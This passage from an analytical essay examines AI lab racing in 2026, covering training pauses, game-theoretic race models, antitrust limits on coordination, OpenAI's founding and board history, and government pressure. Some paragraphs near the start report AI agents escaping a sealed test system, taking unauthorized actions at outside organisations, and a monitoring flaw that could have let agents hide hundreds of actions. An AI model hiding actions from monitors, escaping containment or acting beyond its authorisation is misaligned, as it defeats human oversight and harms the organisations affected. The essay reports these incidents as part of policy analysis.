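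Outside reviewers could shorten such lags. METR spent more than two months working with Anthropic that autumn, and on October 22 METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The reviewers found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though they hadn't verified this. Both reviews gave outsiders more access than public tests do, but neither was designed to let rivals know promptly when training stopped or started.

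### Whether rivals slowed in response

Anthropic's summer pause is the most likely example of a response to a rival. OpenAI's disclosure of its July incident led Anthropic to look for similar problems, and OpenAI's account of how a model had escaped a sealed test system persuaded Anthropic to strengthen its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the two companies' pauses together.

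The timing suggests, however, that Anthropic was reacting to the danger more than to OpenAI's restraint. Its pause had lasted several weeks and was mostly over by August 31, so it probably began before OpenAI announced its own on August 18. Two labs that discover the same fault in their systems may both stop to repair it even if neither cares what the other does, so matching pauses aren't necessarily a sign of cooperation.

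Product releases show no clear slowdown either. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was already available when OpenAI launched Astra in September. Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon arrived within the next seven weeks, a period that included OpenAI's second pause. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic and Google ignored OpenAI's restraint, because a model released during a rival's pause has usually finished most of its training before the pause began. A response to the pause would appear in training schedules, or in a gap between releases months later.

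### What a short pause costs

The pauses contradict static race models less clearly than they seem to, because a small departure from a lab's best choice barely lowers its expected gain. Suppose two labs in the basic contest each spend 25 to compete for a prize of 100, and one cuts its spending to 24, a 4 percent reduction equivalent to losing about two weeks in a year. Its chance of winning falls from 50 to about 49 percent, but it saves 1, so its expected gain falls only from 25 to 24.98.

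If the lab halved its effort, its expected gain would fall to 20.8. That cut is 12.5 times as large as the one from two weeks of restraint, but the loss is about 200 times as large. A lab's acceptance of two weeks of restraint is therefore almost no evidence of whether it would accept six months.

A pause that leaves chips idle is more expensive than this, because the lab has already paid for them. If the lab saved nothing by cutting its effort, it would lose about 1 from the small cut and 16.7 from the large one. OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", although most of its systems could do other work in the meantime.

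The lost progress would also be too small for outsiders to detect. The frontier usually gains about half a point on Epoch AI's index in two weeks, and about 0.4 points in the 11 days the pause lasted. Even if progress stopped completely, the loss would be far smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

OpenAI's lasting safeguards may put it at a greater disadvantage than its pauses. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses extra compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the computation being monitored. If a lab in the basic contest had to pay 20 percent more than its rival for every unit of effort, its chance of winning would fall to 45 percent and its expected gain from 25 to 20.7. The actual disadvantage is smaller because the 20 percent applies only when OpenAI runs models under monitoring, and the figure varies greatly between tasks. But monitoring continues after training restarts.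 OpenAI also decided to use stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet in frontier training, which may make some skills harder to teach.

### Why the labs paused

Security repairs explain most of the timing of OpenAI's pauses. Both of its training pauses ended soon after it made the repairs they were meant for, though a lab that wanted to give safety research in general time to catch up would have had a reason to wait longer. OpenAI let each kind of work restart once it met the new requirements, gave priority to safety research, and acknowledged that the summer pause "did not halt all research".

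The labs also had private reasons to make those repairs. In most race models a disaster harms every lab, but when a lab's AI breaks into another company's systems, that lab is the one likely to face lawsuits and lose customers. It would want to prevent such break-ins even if every rival kept racing. By October 23, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

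Reputation mattered particularly to OpenAI because it was selling AI for defence against cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that the company regarded these sales as a critical source of revenue. Customers would presumably hesitate to buy protection from a company that couldn't contain its own models, so a visible pause might have helped later sales.

Fear of regulation is harder to assess. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay Astra, which suggests that OpenAI cared about the government's opinion. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks. Once a framework is a legal document, a company takes a greater risk by ignoring it. This may partly explain why OpenAI slowed Astra's development when its framework required it.

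A comfortable lead is a less likely explanation for OpenAI's pauses. When Astra launched, it was narrowly ahead of Fable 5.1 on one capability index and behind on another. A lead could help explain Anthropic's spring freeze, since Anthropic had just developed Mythos. But OpenAI released a model with similar hacking ability that same month, and either company could have misjudged the gap because it couldn't see the other's unreleased models.

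The Astra delay is the hardest of these events to explain by private harm alone, because the model hadn't yet hurt anyone. Even so, the delay lasted less than four weeks, and releasing Astra without safeguards might have exposed OpenAI to blame for attacks by its customers. Better evidence of restraint in a longer race would be a lab that stayed slow for months after finishing its repairs while a rival visibly gained on it, but no lab was in that position in 2026.

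### An agreement about audits

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of protection: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor and an independent committee of its board. The accord is voluntary and includes no penalties. Its text suggests that turning the steps into law may make sense later.

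It sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, since each lab gains as much from speeding up as before. Audits could still make development safer at a given speed, but in Gan's model labs offset part of that benefit by going faster. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the same pace. Racing labs would respond by raising the share of compute they use for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, which would bring the risk back up to 66 percent.

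Gan also calculates the effect of every lab using 25 percent of its compute for safety instead of 5. Racing labs would raise capability research to 75 percent of their compute, and the risk would fall to 54 percent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on research, the risk would fall to 4 percent. The 54 percent figure probably understates how much audits would reduce the risk. The racing labs in that calculation leave no compute for customers, because Gan's payoffs don't include revenue from them. Real labs need that revenue, so they would probably increase capability research by less.

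The accord doesn't require companies to publish the results of their audits, so rivals may learn nothing from them. It might have made pacing easier if it had required auditors to report how quickly each lab's internal models were improving. It also leaves out Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, so an American lab that worries mainly about China would have the same reason to hurry as before.

### Why the labs can't simply agree on a pace

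An agreement between labs to slow down is legally risky under American antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts ordinarily treat a deal to limit output as illegal in itself, without considering its benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies these rules to a proposal by Alaga and Schuett. Under their scheme, a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and the other labs pause similar work until everyone has adequate safeguards. The legal risk depends on how they arrange this:

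| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides to pause on its own | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Labs sign a contract to pause together | Considerable, because a court may treat it as a limit on output |
| Each lab promises a shared auditor to pause if any lab's model fails | Uncertain, though objective tests would strengthen the case for weighing benefits |
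| A law requires the pause | None, because the labs are obeying the law |

Every pause in 2026 was of the first kind. An older promise in OpenAI's charter shows how easily a lab could cross the line. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. Felstead points out that OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but assisting a rival would probably involve an agreement, which a court might see as a joint limit on output.

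The federal government couldn't remove the risk just by declining to prosecute, because state attorneys general, private companies and individuals can also bring antitrust cases. Felstead recommends new legislation or clearer guidance from regulators. The law already treats some joint research and organisations that set technical standards more leniently. Gan notes that the accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may itself raise antitrust concerns even though they haven't agreed to limit speed.

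The labs in Fudenberg and Koh's model need no contract, because each responds to the pace it sees. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat such unspoken coordination as an agreement, so two labs could probably adjust to each other's pace lawfully if they never discussed it. But silence is a serious handicap at the intermediate levels of hazard where the outcome depends on what each lab expects the other to do. Public statements such as Amodei's essay can influence those expectations. If rivals replied by promising to slow down on the same terms, a court might have to decide whether they had made an agreement.

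## Boards, staff, states and beliefs: what a single-player model leaves out

A lab that promises to slow down has to keep its promise even if its directors, owners or staff change. Race models leave out this problem by treating each lab as one player with fixed aims. OpenAI's history is a good test of that simplification, because a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, made many of the founders' private emails public. The collection is selective because each side released messages that helped its own case, but the founders wrote most of them years before the lawsuit.

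### A lab founded so that Google wouldn't win

In a May 2015 email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk gave a more personal explanation in court. According to Fortune (2026), he testified that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life.

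When OpenAI publicly announced its founding in December 2015, it named no rival to beat. It wrote only that the world would need a leading research institution able to put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest" (OpenAI, 2015).

Altman's argument starts from the same assumption as Tan's model, that somebody will build AGI whatever one player does. It also explains a kind of entry that the patent-race models leave out. In those models, firms enter until expected profit falls to zero. People who fear the leader may enter even if they expect to lose money, to keep the leader from winning.

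Whether a new lab makes the world safer depends on how the leader reacts. Suppose the founders think the leader's AGI would have a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, and their own a 10 percent chance. If they expect to win a quarter of the time and nothing else changes, their entry lowers the risk from 30 to 25 percent. But if competition makes both labs hurry, and this adds more than five percentage points to the risk from each lab's AGI, their entry increases the overall risk, even by their own estimates. The 10 percent may also be too low, since most founders think well of their own lab.

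OpenAI's entry started a competition for researchers. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits, and OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000 the next day. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That advice is sensible for a lab trying to win, but if every lab follows it, each will think its rivals are closer than they are. In the public-information version of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams take more risks when they think they are close to each other.

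Musk wanted OpenAI to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to "avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". The announcement gave the larger figure but added that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Models in which labs respond to each other's spending usually assume that each lab sees what the others really spend, but Google saw a figure that Musk had chosen partly for how it would sound.

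### How internal disputes created competitors

By 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise more money, and Musk wanted initial control of it. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis might create one, but that Musk's terms would let Musk create one too. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their own decisions. Altman later testified that when the founders asked what would happen to Musk's control after his death, Musk suggested passing it to his children (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Musk left the board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023.

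Anthropic also began with a split at OpenAI, but fear of a rival explains its founding less well. In Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario Amodei said that he and his colleagues believed that more compute would keep making models better and that safety needed separate work, and that they trusted each other and wanted to work together. He did not say that they feared what OpenAI would build. In 2026 he put more weight on distrust, asking why anyone would argue with people "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026). A timeline by The Decoder adds disputes over control of the language-model projects and credit for them.

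A single-player model treats a lab as one decision-maker, so it can't represent a lab that splits over a disagreement. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and its safety level is the average of the levels they want. If 70 want 0.4 and 30 want 0.8, the lab chooses 0.52. If the 30 more careful researchers leave to start their own lab, the two labs choose 0.4 and 0.8. If each lab's chance of winning matches its share of the researchers, the expected safety of the winner is still 0.52. The split therefore lowers expected safety only if the two labs then pressure each other to move faster, and raises it if the careful lab attracts more talent and money than expected for its size.

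Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Less than a year after Anthropic published this explanation, Claude 3 Opus led Epoch AI's capability index.

Anthropic, which hadn't promised to stay behind, argued that many serious safety problems might appear only in the most capable systems, so a cautious lab that fell far behind couldn't study them. In most race models, a lab that cares more about safety goes slower. Anthropic's reasoning gives such a lab a motive to keep up, which makes it harder to infer a lab's aims from its speed.

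### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI was trying to build safe AGI and was not "willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". Later that year, OpenAI turned this attitude into a promise in its charter to help a careful project that gets close to AGI first. OpenAI suggests that a typical trigger for this help would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

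In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's terms, the clause sets OpenAI's enmity towards a careful rival at about zero, which removes the reason to cut safety. If every lab made this promise and believed the other labs' promises, the result might improve safety more than any of the pauses of 2026.

But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough for the promise to apply, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements, which carry the antitrust risks that Felstead describes. Because no rival made the same promise, a rival also benefits from appearing safer and closer to success than it is.

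OpenAI's example of a trigger for no longer competing with a careful rival is a better-than-even chance that the rival will build AGI within two years. This trigger works poorly when several labs are about equally close to AGI. Suppose three careful rivals each have an independent 30 percent chance of building it within two years. The probability that at least one succeeds is 66 percent, but no single rival has a better-than-even chance, so under this trigger OpenAI could keep competing with all three until one of them succeeded.

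It is also unclear whether OpenAI still stands by the clause. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited it, along with a cap on investors' returns, as a way to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The newer *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, does not include the clause. It says instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Desmarais (2026) concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside. However, the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company had not clearly withdrawn the promise.

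OpenAI has rewritten its aims before. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, notes that the word "safely" eventually disappeared. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, shows that the 2024 revision left one sentence, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. A mission statement is a poor measure of how carefully a company tests its models, but a rival deciding whether to rely on a company's promise has to consider whether it will still hold after the people who made it leave.

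The courts haven't settled how far OpenAI's founding promises bind it. In May 2026, a jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure, according to Fortune (2026).

### The board that couldn't keep its decision

OpenAI's founders meant the board to be a safeguard. Emails that OpenAI published show that in 2015 Altman planned to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. In November 2023, the board used its most basic power and dismissed Altman as chief executive, but he was back within five days.

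The board's members disagreed with Altman about more than the speed of research. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims*, reports that two former directors testified in 2026 about concerns over his honesty. Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had voted for the dismissal, according to Fortune (2024). The episode is therefore a poor test of whether a board can choose safety over speed, though it is a better test of whether the board controlled the lab.

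More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Lopatto (2026) attributes Altman's return to pressure from the staff and from Microsoft, OpenAI's investor and close partner. The staff may have acted out of loyalty, because they disagreed with the board, or to protect their own shares in the company's profits, and the threat alone doesn't show which.

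If a lab's staff and suppliers can move to a rival, its board can slow the lab only as far as they will accept. Suppose two labs each supply 25 units of effort, and one board decides to slow down. If staff responsible for 90 percent of that lab's effort move to the rival, the lab keeps 2.5 units and the rival has 47.5. Total effort is still 50, so the race is no slower, but the cautious lab's share of the effort, and so its chance of winning, has fallen from 50 to 5 percent.

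A change of control can also change how much a lab values winning. In the basic contest, suppose the leaders of one lab value winning at 40 and its rival values it at 100. The first lab spends 8.2 and the rival spends 20.4, whereas each would spend 25 if both valued winning at 100. If new leaders take over the first lab and value winning at 100, their best reply to the rival's 20.4 is to spend 24.8. If the rival can't react in time, its chance of winning falls from 71 to 45 percent.

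A rival that foresees this possibility will be reluctant to cut its spending. One lab's restraint is therefore worth less to the others than a model with fixed aims implies, even if everyone believes the lab's current leaders. Those leaders could make their restraint more credible by giving outsiders some power over the lab, but only if the outsiders can use that power. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer argued that the OpenAI Foundation was only nominally in charge of the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The jury never had to decide whether he was right.

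Staff can also push for caution, as many Anthropic employees tried to do in 2026 by signing a letter on pacing. Like OpenAI's staff in 2023, they can threaten to leave, but the threat is weaker if they would have to join a less careful lab.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Labs also act on what they believe about their rivals. In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a contest for dominance could help start one, and could make careful discussion and cooperation harder. They distinguished these dangers of race rhetoric from the dangers of an actual race and of one side winning it.

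This argument holds only in some games. Suppose two labs get 60 each if both pause and 40 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 50 and the other gets 20. Each lab does better by pausing if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will pause. If race talk lowers a lab's confidence from 70 to 60 percent, it will race, even though the technology and the rival's plans have not changed. But if racing alone were worth 70 instead of 50, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each lab would race whatever it expected the other to do, so softening the language would not change its choice.

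OpenAI's founding is evidence that beliefs matter, because Altman's belief that someone would build AI anyway led him to create another competitor. People also use the race as a reason not to seek an agreement. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could break out too easily. If governments accept this argument and never negotiate, they won't find out whether it was true.

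The obvious objection is that the labs would compete however people described their situation. They sell similar products to the same customers and bid for the same researchers. In early 2016, Google was already paying $600,000 a year in stock, on top of salary, to a researcher OpenAI wanted to hire. Labs would notice a rival's better model even if nobody called the competition a race. Competition could also cause race talk, in which case the two would increase together even if the talk had no effect on competition.

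This reply is convincing about commercial competition, but less so about how labs and governments would respond to a proposal to slow down. Their response depends on what each expects the others to do, and talk of a race influences those expectations.

The best evidence from competition between countries is mixed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that Americans widely believe a race with China is under way, while China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American talk exaggerates the race, but years of it haven't yet provoked the Chinese response that the theory predicts. A government that sped up its AI programme after a rival's speech, before seeing any change in the rival's technology, would be clearer evidence for the theory.

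### Who benefits from the race story

According to Rendall and colleagues, a congressional commission recommended in 2024 that the United States fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Altman had made the same comparison in his 2015 email. In 2026, Donald Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, emphasized speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals.

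Companies can use this story to argue for lighter rules at home and stricter controls on foreign competitors. It can also help them raise money, since investors pay more for a stake in a decisive contest than in an ordinary market. It helps with recruitment too. Musk told OpenAI's founding team that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", and in the same email called hiring the best people their most important task. The story also helps officials who want a larger budget or fewer restrictions.

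People who warn against racing also have a motive to describe AI development as a race. Anthropic gives the danger of competitive races as one of its reasons for concern about AI, and researchers who study the problem depend on others taking it seriously. These motives don't make the description false, but they are a reason to give more weight to budgets, training schedules and private emails than to speeches. The emails of OpenAI's founders suggest that their fear of Google was real.

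### The state as a customer and regulator

Governments can change a lab's reward for winning, the cost of its effort and what it is allowed to do. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted military use of its AI. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, while OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War, according to Desmarais.

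A large customer can set labs against each other even if they share an objection to its terms. Suppose a government contract is worth 20, and a lab that accepts the government's terms loses the equivalent of 5 in principles or reputation. If both labs refuse, the government accepts their terms and splits the contract, so each gets 10. If only one accepts, it gets 15 and the other gets nothing. If both accept, each gets 5. Both labs would prefer to refuse together, but whatever the other does, each does better by accepting.

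Other customers can reverse this. Desmarais reports that some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude after OpenAI's deal. In the example, if customers worth more than 5 switched from the lab that accepted to the lab that refused, each lab would do better to refuse, whatever the other did. Anthropic's valuation reached $800 billion that April, about the same as OpenAI's, so the government's punishment didn't ruin the company. The valuation doesn't show whether Anthropic gained by refusing, because its models and sales were also improving.

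A government can also make agreement harder without meaning to. Felstead notes that in 2024 Anthropic asked for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation antitrust law permits, and that the possibility of a lawsuit may deter labs from cooperating even if they would win.

Export controls can be modeled as an increase in the price of effort. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. If two countries compete in the basic contest and controls double the price of compute for one, that country's effort falls from 25 to 11.1 units and its chance of winning falls from 50 to 33 percent. The other country also reduces its effort, from 25 to 22.2 units, because its rival is competing less hard.

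In this example, the controls slow the whole race. But the restricted country still spends 22.2 in money, almost as much as before, and has a strong reason to put some of that money into making its own chips. If it succeeds, the price difference disappears. Controls may also convince its government that the other side is trying to win, which would make a later agreement less likely.

### When to model labs and states separately

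Unlike a lab, a state can force all its labs to follow a common rule, and it can attack a rival that is about to win. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a shift in power could cause a war before anyone reaches superintelligence. AI capability is harder to measure than a missile stockpile, so two governments might each expect to win. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure that protects a nuclear deterrent. A government that feared losing its deterrent might still act quickly in a crisis. A race model in which the loser loses only money can't represent this risk of war.

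Combining the two races into one also hides how long the American labs could slow down together without losing their lead. The leading American labs are within weeks of each other, while Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. A single American lab that slows down may lose its place almost at once. If all the American labs slowed to half speed together, Chinese labs working at their usual pace would need about 14 months to catch up. If the Chinese labs also slowed, to three quarters of their usual pace, because they had less to copy, they would need 28 months.

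If a domestic rule slowed American labs, China might therefore still need a year or more to catch up, even if an American executive gives China as the reason for not slowing down. This estimate assumes that China's lag is real, though either country could have better models that it hasn't released, and that China would not respond to the slowdown by investing more.

Two separate models are useful as long as several labs compete inside each country and its government can impose rules on all of them. One model describes how labs behave under given rules, and the other describes how governments choose those rules while taking each other into account. If a government merged its labs into a single national project, the domestic race would end and a model of two states would be enough. The project's directors, staff and suppliers might still disagree about its purpose.
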